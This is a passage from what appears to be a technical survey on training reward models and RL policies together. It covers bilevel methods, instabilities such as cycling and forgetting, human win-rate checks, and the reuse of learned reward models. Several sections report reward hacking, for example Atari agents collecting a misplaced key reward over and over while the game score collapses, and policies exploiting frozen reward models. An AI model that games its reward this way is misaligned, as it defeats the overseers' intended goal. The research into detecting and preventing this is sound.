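$$\max_\phi\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(\text{chosen})-r_\phi(\text{rejected})\big)\big],$$

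where $\pi_\phi$ is again the best policy for the reward, and $w$ sets the weight of the demonstrations. The comparisons come from a fixed collection, so they contribute only a direct term. The demonstrations affect the reward model only through the policy, so simple alternation would ignore them altogether.

The closed-form policy makes this part of the gradient easy to calculate. Since $\pi_\phi$ is proportional to $\rho\,e^{r_\phi/\beta}$,

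$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y')\big]\Big).$$

Averaged over the demonstrations, this raises the reward of demonstrated behaviour and lowers the reward of the policy's current behaviour, much as a discriminator would. AIHF alternates between improving the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning and updating the reward model on a demonstration, a sample from the policy and a stored comparison. If $w = 0$, the policy no longer affects the reward model and the method becomes sequential training, as the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

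Li and colleagues show that the usual pipeline adds a reward implied by the demonstrations to the reward learned from comparisons, while AIHF pools both kinds of data. For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 demonstrations show response A and the rest show B, while B wins four of five comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, the usual pipeline multiplies the 4 to 1 odds for A from the demonstrations by the 1 to 4 odds from the comparisons, so the five comparisons cancel the 1,000 demonstrations and the final policy writes A half the time. With AIHF, 801 of the 1,005 pooled observations favour A, or 80%.

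Pooling works less well when people can recognise better answers than they can write. If 800 of 1,000 demonstrations show B, but A wins 900 of 1,000 comparisons, the pipeline's policy writes A 69% of the time, while AIHF's policy writes it only 55% of the time.

AIHF has a convergence guarantee for both levels. Over $K$ reward updates, the bounds on the average squared gradient and on the average gap between the log-probabilities of the current policy and the best policy both shrink as $K^{-1/2}$. The gradient formula requires samples from the best policy for the current reward, but the algorithm uses samples from the partly trained policy instead.

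Li and colleagues tested AIHF on policies of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with scores from a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. Averaged over three runs, AIHF eventually scored higher than the sequential pipeline at every size. In the test that measured KL divergence, it also stayed closer to the starting model. Li and colleagues then used AIHF to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on 61,100 comparisons and 208,000 demonstrations, and it did better than its competitors across six standard tests. They call one competitor, Zephyr 7B Beta, an RLHF model, but its developers trained it with DPO, without a separate reward model.

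AIHF's reward model learns from more data than the sequential pipeline's and also keeps changing with the policy, so comparing the two methods doesn't separate these effects. Testing AIHF against a frozen reward model trained on both demonstrations and comparisons would show how much updating the reward model alongside the policy contributes. AIHF collects no new human judgements during training, so its results don't measure the benefit of labelling the policy's current behaviour.

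### Updating at two speeds

PARL's guarantee requires many policy steps for every reward step, which uses a lot of samples. Zeng and colleagues instead update everything at every step but give the policy a larger step size than the reward model. The reward then changes so slowly relative to the policy that the policy stays close to its optimum without a separate inner loop.

In one version, the reward model's step size after $k$ steps is proportional to $k^{-2/3}$ and the policy's to $k^{-1/2}$. After a million steps, the reward model's step size has shrunk by a factor of 10,000 and the policy's by a factor of 1,000, so the ratio between them has grown tenfold. The network that estimates future reward also has to learn faster than the policy, since the policy relies on its estimates.

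To avoid the Hessian, Zeng and colleagues train two policies. One maximises the learned reward $J$, including a bonus for keeping its choices random. The other maximises $J - wF$, where $w$ is now a small penalty weight and $F$ is the outer loss. The data term is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{w}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{reward only}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{reward and outer loss}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big).$$

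In the two-response example at $g = 2.20$, the first policy writes A 90% of the time. With $w = 0.1$, the second policy writes A 89.46% of the time, because more mixed pairs would lower the outer loss. Dividing the difference of 0.0054 by 0.1 gives 0.054, close to the exact data term of 0.053. A smaller $w$ brings the estimate closer to the exact value, but sampling noise has more effect because a smaller difference is divided by a smaller number.

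If the weight of the randomness bonus stays fixed, the bound on the smallest squared gradient so far shrinks as $k^{-1/3}$, where $k$ is the number of steps, so halving it takes eight times as many steps. Zeng and colleagues also prove convergence for the original problem, without the bonus, by gradually reducing the bonus's weight. The bound then shrinks as $k^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes 1,024 times as many steps. The proofs cover a finite set of situations and actions, with a separate table entry for each combination, and require every situation to be a possible starting point.

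Zeng and colleagues also tested the effect of dropping the data term. They trained a four-layer language model to write cheerful tweets, alongside a four-layer reward model, with a rule-based sentiment analyser choosing the better tweet in each pair. Their method produced more positive tweets than simple alternation, which updated both models after every pair, and did substantially better than sequential training. They attribute the advantage over alternation to the direct term pointing in a different direction from the total gradient. Because the same analyser supplied the labels and scored the results, the experiment shows that their method better optimised the analyser's score, but not that it produced a more accurate reward model.

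### Which assumptions fail for large networks

The proofs require the inner problem to have a well-behaved optimum, which it usually lacks without a penalty or a randomness bonus. In the two-response example with no KL penalty, the best policy writes only A when the gap $g$ is positive and only B when it is negative. The policy's derivative with respect to $g$ is therefore zero everywhere except at $g = 0$, where it doesn't exist.

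Many proofs also use the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which requires the squared slope of the inner objective to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the shortfall, so a policy can get stuck only at the optimum. Chakraborty and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that common kinds of policy meet this condition, while Zeng and colleagues say these policies don't meet it unless the objective includes something like the randomness bonus. The two-response example supports Zeng and colleagues. Without a penalty, the shortfall is $g(1-p)$ and the slope is $g\,p(1-p)$. The squared slope divided by the shortfall is $g\,p^2(1-p)$, which goes to zero as the policy approaches the optimum, so no fixed positive multiple works.

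An invertible Hessian is an even less realistic assumption. A language model turns a list of scores into probabilities, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some parameter changes therefore don't affect the policy, and the Hessian has no inverse because it is zero in those directions. The score tables that Zeng and colleagues analyse have the same problem, although setting one score in each situation to zero would remove this cause of it.

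*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) drops some of these requirements. Like AIHF, its method uses the closed-form policy to calculate the data term, but for preferences over the policy's own behaviour instead of demonstrations, and for tasks with many steps. The method needs neither a Hessian nor the earlier assumption that the outer loss meets the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and it allows several inner optima and continuous actions. Halving the bound on the squared gradient takes roughly four times as many samples, compared with eight times for the best previous method in the paper's comparison.

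For a language model, one could estimate this data term from several responses to the same prompt and the reward model's gradient for each. The formula divides by the penalty weight, so at $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies sampling noise by ten. Saxena and colleagues assume that the trained policy and its derivative are close to the closed-form ones. Any mismatch leaves an error in the gradient that more samples don't remove.

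That mismatch could be large in practice, because a policy in joint training seldom gets close to its optimum before the reward changes again. Suppose the policy in the two-response example is at $g = \theta = 0$ and the reward model raises the gap slightly. Under the closed form, the log-odds rise by the same amount, but one policy-gradient step with a step size of 0.1 raises them by only a fortieth of that. The policy in Asghari and colleagues' online method takes two steps between reward updates, and its KL penalty ties it to a moving anchor, so it has no fixed inner optimum to differentiate. Over such a short interval, the reward model has little effect on its next batch of data, and ignoring the data term probably introduces little error. Over hundreds of updates, these effects add up, and none of the convergence proofs covers that case for a large network.

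## Why joint training becomes unstable and what steadies it

Casper and colleagues identify two problems with training a reward model and a policy together. Each network shapes what the other learns from, so an error in one can grow as it passes through the other. Engineers also have to decide how often to refresh the labels. Casper and colleagues think better methods could solve both problems without giving up learning from human feedback. In practice, these problems lead to several different failures, and fixing one can make another worse.

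### Cycling

When the reward model is a discriminator, the two networks can circle a solution without ever reaching it. Suppose the demonstrations show the plug upright. Let $y$ be the policy's average tilt, positive to the left and negative to the right, and let $x$ be how strongly the current reward favours leaning left. The policy's reward for tilting is then

$$f(x,y) = xy.$$

The policy changes $y$ to raise $f$, while the discriminator changes $x$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$, an upright plug and a reward that ignores tilt. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, derive the same product from a very simple generator and discriminator. If both networks update at the same time with step size $\eta$, the new values are

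$$x \leftarrow x - \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta x.$$

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution, $x^2 + y^2$, by $1+\eta^2$. At $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step, or 1.64 after 100 steps. The networks also circle the solution about once every 63 steps. When the reward favours left, the plugs lean left. The discriminator then lowers the reward for left until the reward favours right, and the plugs swing over. A smaller step size slows this spiral but doesn't stop it.

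If the discriminator updates first and the policy then uses the new $x$, the distance from the solution stops growing. These alternating updates keep $x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$ constant, so a run that starts at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ stays at a distance between 0.98 and 1.03 indefinitely. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) calls this a limit cycle. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that alternating updates stay bounded in all games of this type if the step size is small enough, and notes that practitioners already tend to alternate.

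Getting to the solution takes something more:

- **Averaged weights.** Points on a circle average out to its centre. After 1,000 alternating steps from a distance of 1, the average of all the parameters so far is within about 0.02 of the solution. With simultaneous updates, the average diverges too. Averaging requires only an extra copy of the parameters, but large networks aren't linear, so the average may not be a good network. In Su and colleagues' video experiments, it only slowed the collapse.
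- **Extrapolation.** The program works out where both networks would be after the next step and uses the gradients from there. In the example, this shrinks the distance to 0.61 of its initial value in 100 steps. It needs two gradient calculations per update, or one if the program reuses the previous look-ahead gradient. Gidel and colleagues report that their methods improved standard image-quality scores by 4–6%.
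- **Anchors.** A penalty of strength 0.1 that pulls both $x$ and $y$ towards zero shrinks the distance almost exactly as fast as extrapolation. A KL penalty works in a similar way, but its anchor is rarely at the solution. If the policy's anchor were at a tilt of 1, the run would settle at a tilt of 0.01. If both penalties had a strength of 1, it would settle at 0.5.
- **Unequal update rates.** Slowing down one network doesn't stop the simultaneous spiral, because the growth depends on the product of the two step sizes. But if a penalty gives the policy a definite best response and the policy is fast enough to reach it, the plugs always lean the way the current reward favours. Every discriminator update then reduces the bias. The price is a slower reward model, which takes longer to correct other errors.

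*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* tested many such settings by training more than 500,000 agents. Without other limits on the discriminator, its best learning rate was 0.000001, compared with 0.0001 to 0.0003 for the policy. This may have little to do with cycling, as the paper suggests that the low rate acts as a *regulariser*, a restriction that reduces overfitting. With a regulariser built into the discriminator's network, the learning rate mattered much less. The best regulariser overall was *spectral normalisation*, which limits how sharply the output can change with the input. On the four easiest tasks, regularisers made little or no difference.

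Cycling is less of a concern when the reward model learns from human labels, because the two networks then don't compete.

### Outdated value estimates

When the reward changes, a value network's estimates of future reward become outdated. Suppose the arm keeps scraping the socket's rim and earns 0.8 for each movement. With a discount of 0.99, the value network learns to predict a total of 80. People then label scraping as bad, the reward falls to 0.1, and the correct total becomes 10. But the next target is $0.1 + 0.99 \times 80 = 79.3$, because most of it comes from the old estimate. Even if the network matches every new target exactly, it takes 69 rounds of updates to close half the gap. Meanwhile, the arm keeps scraping. Engineers can detect the lag by comparing the network's predictions with the rewards the policy then collects.

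Old rewards in a replay buffer make the lag worse. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, describes soft actor-critic as not robust to a changing reward because it reuses past experience. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by rescoring the buffer after every reward model update. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a controlled test of rescoring. Its method starts with poor recordings, all given a reward of zero, and normally rescores them as the reward model improves. A simulated walker performed worse when those rewards stayed at zero throughout training, though the published comparison covers only this task.

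*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, describes the computation needed for relabelling as the main limitation of this approach. How much this matters depends on how often the reward model changes. Rescoring a buffer of 500,000 records takes 500,000 evaluations of the reward model. Scoring records only when the program draws them, in batches of 256 per step, takes as many evaluations in about 2,000 steps. Rescoring the whole buffer therefore takes less computation if the reward model changes every 20,000 steps, but far more if it changes at every step.

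Untrained networks cause similar trouble at the start of a run. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, policies pretrained to copy demonstrations often got worse quickly, because their updates relied on a value network and a discriminator with random parameters. One remedy is to train the reward model for a while before using its scores to train the policy. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model policy to answer questions by searching for information, alongside a second model that writes criteria for each step and scores it. For the first few passes through the data, the policy's reward depends only on whether its final answer is correct, while the scoring model learns from the same attempts. The paper's main ablations change what the scoring model reads and writes, so they don't show how much this initial period contributes.

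### Forgetting

Once the arm reliably finds the socket, its recent attempts include tilted plugs but no plugs lying on the table. A classifier trained only on recent attempts may begin to give a high score to a plug on the table, because nothing in its current data contradicts that score. If the policy then starts dropping plugs again, people have to label the same failure a second time. The return of an old fault is a symptom of this forgetting, which engineers can test for by measuring each new reward model's accuracy on labelled examples from earlier in the run.

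The usual remedy is *replay*, which means keeping old examples in the training data. Replay limits the reward model's error on old behaviour, just as on-policy data limit its error on current behaviour, but the limit loosens as the run gets longer. If half the data cover ten earlier rounds equally, each of those rounds makes up a twentieth of the data, and the model's error on it could be 20 times the average.

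There is good evidence that replay helps discriminators. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that the largest possible store of past behaviour worked best as a source of negative examples. Ma and colleagues' discriminator also became steadier with replay, though it matched the current policy less exactly.

The evidence that forgetting is harmful is weaker for human preferences. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, old comparisons helped mainly by adding data, so forgetting probably did little harm over four rounds. Keeping all the old comparisons helped from the second round onwards, mostly at KL divergences of 50 to 200 nats.

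### Loss of variety

Joint training corrects overrated behaviour more easily than underrated behaviour. Casper and colleagues explain that features with overestimated rewards become more common in the feedback data, while features with underestimated rewards disappear from it. A score that is too low can then go uncorrected, as it can with a frozen reward model.

Suppose the starting model writes responses A and B equally often and people like them equally, but the reward model scores B half a point lower. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy writes B only 0.7% of the time, so only about one comparison in 75 contains both responses and can correct the error. If the error is a full point, only about one comparison in 11,000 contains both.

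In controlled experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies that had lost their variety did not recover even with new comparisons. Policies that restarted each round kept improving, although their comparisons were sampled in the same way.

Training can degrade severely when a model supplies its own reward. *Co-RL* (2026) tested several such methods on mathematical reasoning. With two of them, the rewards varied less and less while the answers became excessively long. A third, TTRL, treats the model's most common answer as correct. It increasingly reinforced wrong answers, and performance collapsed late in training. *Co-RL* instead had two different language models supply each other's rewards. The rewards stayed varied, and both models finished about 22 percentage points ahead of TTRL on a maths test. But this approach requires a second model and can't correct a mistake that both models make.

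Engineers can measure variety by counting the distinct responses to a prompt or tracking the spread of their scores. An entropy bonus or a KL anchor keeps the policy producing alternatives, but some of them will be poor. Engineers can also take one response in each comparison from the starting model. In the example, half of all comparisons would then contain both A and B. But fewer labels would compare the policy's own responses with each other, and Li and Yan's example shows that the method fails if the starting model nearly always writes something bad.

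### Drift in the size of the scores

With a frozen reward model, engineers can choose a KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ that suits the size of the model's scores. In joint training, the scores can grow or shrink, which changes the effect of the penalty even though $\beta$ stays the same. The best policy depends on $r/\beta$, where $r$ is the score, so tripling every score has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by three. A policy that chose the better of two responses 73% of the time would then choose it 95% of the time.

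The gaps between the reward model's scores can grow simply because the model trains for longer. If people always prefer the same clip, widening the gap from 1 to 3 reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.05, and widening it further keeps reducing the loss. The gaps can also shrink as comparisons get harder. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74% accurate on early comparisons and 67% accurate on later ones. If every comparison within a group were equally hard and the model's probabilities were accurate, the typical gap would fall from 1.05 to 0.71, making the KL penalty about one and a half times as strong relative to the reward.

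A general rise in scores also favours longer episodes, like those of the arm that hovered near the socket. With a discount of 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step adds up to 10 to a value estimate. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a reward that was always positive did much better than the alternatives on tasks where longer episodes usually meant better behaviour, such as walking without falling. The advantage disappeared once training also accounted for the time after an episode ended, so the policies had apparently been learning largely from the reward's sign rather than from the demonstrations.

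Normalisation, the rescaling that Christiano and colleagues used, removes the drift but also information about overall quality, because a batch in which every plug is tilted gets the same average reward as one in which every plug is seated. It also works badly once the policy has lost its variety, because rescaling a batch of nearly identical responses can turn tiny random differences into large rewards.

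Tian and colleagues set the scale with a known outcome. Each step's score lies between −1 and 1, and the training loss penalises any difference between the sum of the scores and the final result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This works only for tasks with a checkable result. Both groups built these measures into larger systems, so the support for them comes mainly from the arithmetic and engineers' experience. Engineers can detect drift by scoring a fixed set of recordings with each new version of the reward model.

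### How many labels per policy step

The right number of labels depends on how fast the policy changes. Suppose the reward model overrates tilted plugs, and each policy step raises the log-odds of a tilted plug by 0.1. Their share grows from 1% to 60% in 50 steps. Only comparisons between a tilted plug and a seated one can correct the error. When the share is $p$, such pairs make up $2p(1-p)$ of all comparisons, and the share grows by about $0.1\,p(1-p)$ per step. If people make $m$ comparisons per policy step, the number of useful comparisons before the share reaches 60% is therefore about

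$$\frac{2m\,(0.60-0.01)}{0.1} \approx 12m.$$

One comparison per step gives people about 12 chances to correct the error. One comparison every ten steps gives them about one, which a careless answer could waste. With 64 comparisons per step, they get about 755 chances, but most repeat what the first few dozen have already shown. Casper and colleagues describe this trade-off between exploiting an unreliable reward model and wasting labels. Asghari and colleagues found that shorter rounds gave better results, which fits this calculation.

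A program can train the reward model on the same labels many times, so the number of updates is a separate choice from the number of labels. No single ratio of reward model updates to policy updates suits every system. Su and colleagues made 5 to 10 reward updates for every generator update, while *RL Tango* made one for every three policy updates. Extra updates help the reward model keep up with the policy as it changes, but they also make it overfit if there are too few new labels.

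When labels are scarce, unlabelled behaviour can help train the reward model. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) also trained part of the reward model to predict what each action leads to, using all the agent's experience. They expected this to make the reward more stable between updates. With 50 comparisons labelled by a program, a simulated walker reached 66% of the performance of training on the true reward, compared with 21% for the standard method. But this version collapsed on two robot-arm tasks where another version worked.

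An ensemble of reward models can help show when more labels are needed, since the models tend to disagree more on unfamiliar behaviour. Averaging their scores also cancels some of their separate errors. If half the variance of each model's error is common to all the models, averaging three of them reduces the typical error by only 18%, and the shared error never appears as disagreement. Each extra model also increases the computation needed to produce rewards.

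### Checking a run against human judgements

A reward model can score well on a standard test and still misjudge the current policy's responses. *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models and ten policies of varying quality, and found that beyond a certain point, a better reward model or a better policy no longer improved the result of reinforcement learning. People then compared two of the policies' responses to 1,000 instructions. The best reward model disagreed with them about 40% of the time, although it had done well on the standard test. Removing the instructions that caused disagreement improved subsequent training. The study used sequential training, but a jointly trained reward model needs the same check against human judgments.

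Average scores can also hide errors. Wolf and colleagues compared each reward model's full score distribution with that of the "gold" model that stood in for people. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again as the policy got far from the starting model, even when their averages were close. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

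The most direct safeguard is to have people compare the current policy with a fixed earlier version, keep those judgements out of the training data, and stop training when the win rate falls. Checking 20 saved versions with 400 comparisons each takes 8,000 judgements, or about 133 hours at one minute per judgement. Choosing the version with the highest win rate exaggerates progress because the results are noisy. If all 20 versions were exactly as good as the fixed one, the highest measured win rate would average about 55%, so the chosen version needs a final test on new comparisons.

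A rising learned reward can't replace this check. The reward rises when the policy improves, but also when the policy exploits an error or the scores drift upwards. With a discriminator, it can fall because the policy has improved. The table lists more specific signs of trouble:

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same behaviours come and go at regular intervals | Cycling | Plot a feature of the behaviour, such as tilt, over many updates | Alternating updates, anchors, extrapolation, a slower discriminator |
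| The policy keeps doing something long after its reward has fallen | Outdated value estimates | Compare predicted rewards with those the policy collects | Rescoring stored experience, a head start for the reward model |
| An old fault returns | Forgetting | Test the reward model on labelled examples from earlier in the run | Replay of old comparisons |
| Responses to the same prompt are nearly identical, and new labels change little | Loss of variety | Count distinct responses and measure the spread of their scores | An entropy bonus, anchors, responses from other policies |
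| KL divergence or episode length jumps after a reward model update | Drift in the size or level of the scores | Score fixed recordings with successive reward models | Normalisation, bounded scores, known outcomes |
| Learned reward rises while people's win rate for the policy falls | Too few labels for the speed of the policy | Compare the policy with a fixed earlier version | More labels, smaller policy steps, an earlier stop |
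| Responses still vary, but more labels barely change the reward model's predictions | Too many labels for the speed of the policy | Leave out some of the new labels and compare the resulting reward models | Fewer labels per step, more informative comparisons |

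## Whether a jointly trained reward model can be reused

A joint run produces a trained policy and a reward model, and engineers can either discard the reward model or reuse it. Leike and colleagues count reuse among the advantages of a separate reward model, because a more capable agent can later train on it and people can study it to learn what an agent is optimising for. Both uses depend on the reward model describing the task, but a jointly trained one may describe only the corrections needed by the policy trained alongside it.

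Suppose a success classifier trained alongside the robot arm recognises tilted plugs as failures because this arm tilted plugs and people labelled them. A new arm with a stronger grip might force the plug in upside down. The original arm never did this, so no label covers that failure.

The classifier may also have forgotten how to judge plugs dropped on the table. This doesn't affect the original arm, which no longer drops them. But if dropped plugs make up only one in 1,000 of the classifier's recent training examples and an untrained new arm drops the plug in 80% of its attempts, the bound on the classifier's error loosens by a factor of 800. The new arm encounters the error immediately and may learn to drop plugs for the reward.

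### A new Atari player on a finished reward model

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested reuse on nine games. Ibarz and colleagues first trained agents and reward models together for 50 million steps. The agents started from expert demonstrations, and a program that knew the game score compared 6,800 pairs of clips over the run. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

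The new agent had a finished reward model from its first step, yet in no game did it do significantly better than the jointly trained agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Joint training had reached average scores of about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 in these games. With the frozen reward model, the learned reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. (The paper charts the collapsed scores but doesn't list them.)

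These are also the three games that Ibarz and colleagues added because they are hard to explore. Agents make little progress in them without demonstrations, so the labelled clips probably covered a narrow route through each game and little outside it.

An inspection of the reward model before the new run might not have revealed a problem. Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the game score on the behaviour of the policy trained with that reward. In Montezuma's Revenge the two agreed well. In most games the agreement was better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and Ibarz and colleagues suggest that agents can exploit rewards that arrive at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a reward model gives the reward for a key just before the player touches it, the player can collect the reward repeatedly by stepping back and forth in front of the key.

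Even during joint training, the game score sometimes fell for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. But the exploits lasted only when the reward model was frozen, because otherwise new labels corrected them. The experiment therefore both introduced a new agent and stopped the labelling. Training the original agents further against the frozen reward models would have helped to separate the effects of these two changes.

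### What makes retraining fail

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examines what makes a reward model more or less reusable. The main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is its speed minus a penalty for effort. A program made 2,000 comparisons per run, in 50 rounds. The researchers varied only the agent's total training steps, from 1 million to 8 million, so the shortest runs had one comparison for every 500 steps and the longest had one for every 4,000. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new agents on each.

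With more training between rounds, the original agents did better and the new agents did worse. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because of which clips were compared. In an 8-million-step run, the clips showed mostly good running, while in a 1-million-step run they covered the whole range from bad to good. A new agent runs badly at first, so it needs a reward model that can tell bad running from slightly less bad running. Whatever the cause, engineers who chose the amount of training between rounds by the original agent's performance would have ended up with the least reusable reward model.

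A second experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 cells, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns its reward by staying in the inner room, so the data contain little about the outer one. When the reward model was a single network, some new agents did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When the reward model averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same in both cases, so the difference could not be predicted from their performance.

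The single networks sometimes gave very high rewards to cells in the outer room, and finding one such cell is enough to mislead a new agent. If a network's errors on 200 rarely visited cells were independent, with a standard deviation of one point, the largest error would average about 2.7 points. Averaging five networks with independent errors would reduce this to about 1.2 points, which may be too small to outweigh the real rewards.

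Longer training doesn't always harm reuse. In a smaller grid, new agents did slightly better than the original ones even after long runs, although a measure of the distance between the learned and true rewards had started to increase. McKinney and colleagues warn that remedies from such simple tasks may not work at a larger scale.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) had more success. Its method starts from a human-written reward formula and learns a correction from comparisons. Each comparison pairs a recording of the current policy with one of a fixed reference policy, so the data never come only from the current policy. New policies trained on the corrected rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy.

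In glucose monitoring, however, the new policy got worse when it trained for much longer than the policies in the original run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the original ones. That advice is hard to apply to a more capable agent, which might need far fewer steps than the original to find an exploit.

An untrained reference policy worked about as well as a good one in most cases, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that it matters which situations the policy covers, not how well it performs. This suggests that engineers could easily keep clumsy behaviour in the data. But the written formula probably contributes much of the robustness, since it gives a sensible reward even where there are no comparisons. When the researchers replaced the formula with a random network in a small grid task, the method no longer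 reached near-optimal performance.

### Rewards that transfer to changed environments

Some researchers who study learning from demonstrations are more optimistic about reuse. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL, their adversarial method, to produce a reward that is still usable after imitation has succeeded. According to McKinney and colleagues' review of this work, Fu's team learned rewards that depend only on the situation and tried them on new agents and in new environments.

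Leaving the action out of the reward helps when the environment changes. Suppose an obstacle to the right of the socket makes every demonstrator approach from the left. A reward that also depends on the action can score moving left high and moving right low. If someone moves the obstacle to the left, that reward steers a new arm into it. A reward that depends only on whether the plug is seated remains correct, and the new arm can work out its own route.

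This works only if the true reward also depends on the situation alone. A penalty for pushing too hard, for example, depends on the action. The method also has to separate the value of reaching the goal from the value of being on the way to it. Otherwise the reward could favour positions to the left of the socket just because the demonstrators passed through them.

McKinney and colleagues also cite a 2020 method by Ni and colleagues, whose learned rewards trained new agents to match the expert. Video games are a harder test. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) reports that the leading methods for learning rewards from demonstrations failed on Atari games when Tucker and colleagues tried them in 2018, even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. Rewards learned from demonstrations can therefore transfer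 under suitable conditions, but the method first has to learn a good reward for the original task.

### Reward models for a different language model

A new language model policy usually starts out fluent, so it matters less if the reward model can no longer score clumsy text accurately. Experiments by Wolf and colleagues support this, since policies that restarted each round did well on reward models trained partly or entirely on later policies' responses. But every restart used the same starting model, so the experiments don't show whether the reward models would work with a different one.

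Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, tried different models. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model both to answer questions and to write a *rubric*, a list of grading criteria, for each question. A small judge that never changed scored the answers against the rubric. Training favoured rubrics that led the judge to score better answers higher, treating the model's newer answers as better than its older ones. Li and colleagues then froze the rubric writer and used it to train two other models, with rubrics from GPT-4.1 for comparison. The figures are averages over twelve tests:

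| New policy | GPT-4.1's rubrics | Frozen, jointly trained rubric writer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 64.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 45.7% | 46.9% |

The rubrics were still useful for models that weren't involved in their training. But most of each lead comes from a single test: a coding test for the Qwen model (77.9% against 70.1%) and a general knowledge test for the Llama model (71.4% against 58.8%). Without those tests, the leads shrink to 0.1 and 0.2 points. Li and colleagues didn't try a sequentially trained rubric writer on the new models, so it is unclear whether joint training made transfer easier or harder. The judge was also fixed throughout, so part of the reward had never adapted to the original policy.

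A frozen judge can stay accurate on a new policy if its data come from varied sources. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. Across the 25,600 answers in each run, the average reward never exceeded the new policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. The questions had known answers, though, and a judge of advice or stories may have more weaknesses for a policy to exploit.

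### Auditing and collecting data for reuse

A high score on a standard set of comparisons is weak evidence that a reward model can be reused, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, poorly predicted which reward model would train the better language model, and that the correlation was negative.

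In two other experiments, the more accurate reward model trained the worse policy. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, a conventional frozen reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, and the policy trained with it averaged 59.7% on the twelve tests. The jointly trained rubrics scored 46.0% on RewardBench 2, but their policy averaged 69.3%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared versions of the same judge saved at different points in its training. A version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later, more accurate one.

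Retraining is a more direct test. Engineers freeze the reward model, train several new agents on it, and evaluate the results using human judgment or some other outside check. McKinney and colleagues recommend this as a routine evaluation. One new agent is not enough, because even if a fifth of all agents trained on a reward model turn out badly, five new agents have a 33% chance of all turning out well, and ten have an 11% chance. The agents should also differ in design and train for as long as any later user might train one. This test is slow on a real robot, and each new agent repeats the clumsy and possibly dangerous early stage of training.

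Passing shows only that a reward model works on behaviour like that of the test agents. To make it more widely reliable, engineers have to label behaviour that the original policy doesn't show, or no longer shows. They can keep the early recordings, add attempts by other agents, and stage failures that nobody has seen yet. Sequential training requires much the same work before the policy starts to learn. Joint training avoids this work as long as the reward model is used only for the policy it trains with, but engineers have to do it if they want to reuse the reward model.

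Keeping the comparisons and training a new reward model for each new policy may take fewer resources. The weighting method of Ackermann and colleagues could adapt the old comparisons to the new policy, provided engineers saved the probability of each response during the original run.

Engineers can also use the old reward model as a starting point and resume labelling when the new agent begins to train. The old labels save some work, and people can correct the reward model where the new agent exploits it. In the Atari experiments, such corrections kept the exploits from lasting.

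## When the agent can influence what its reward model learns

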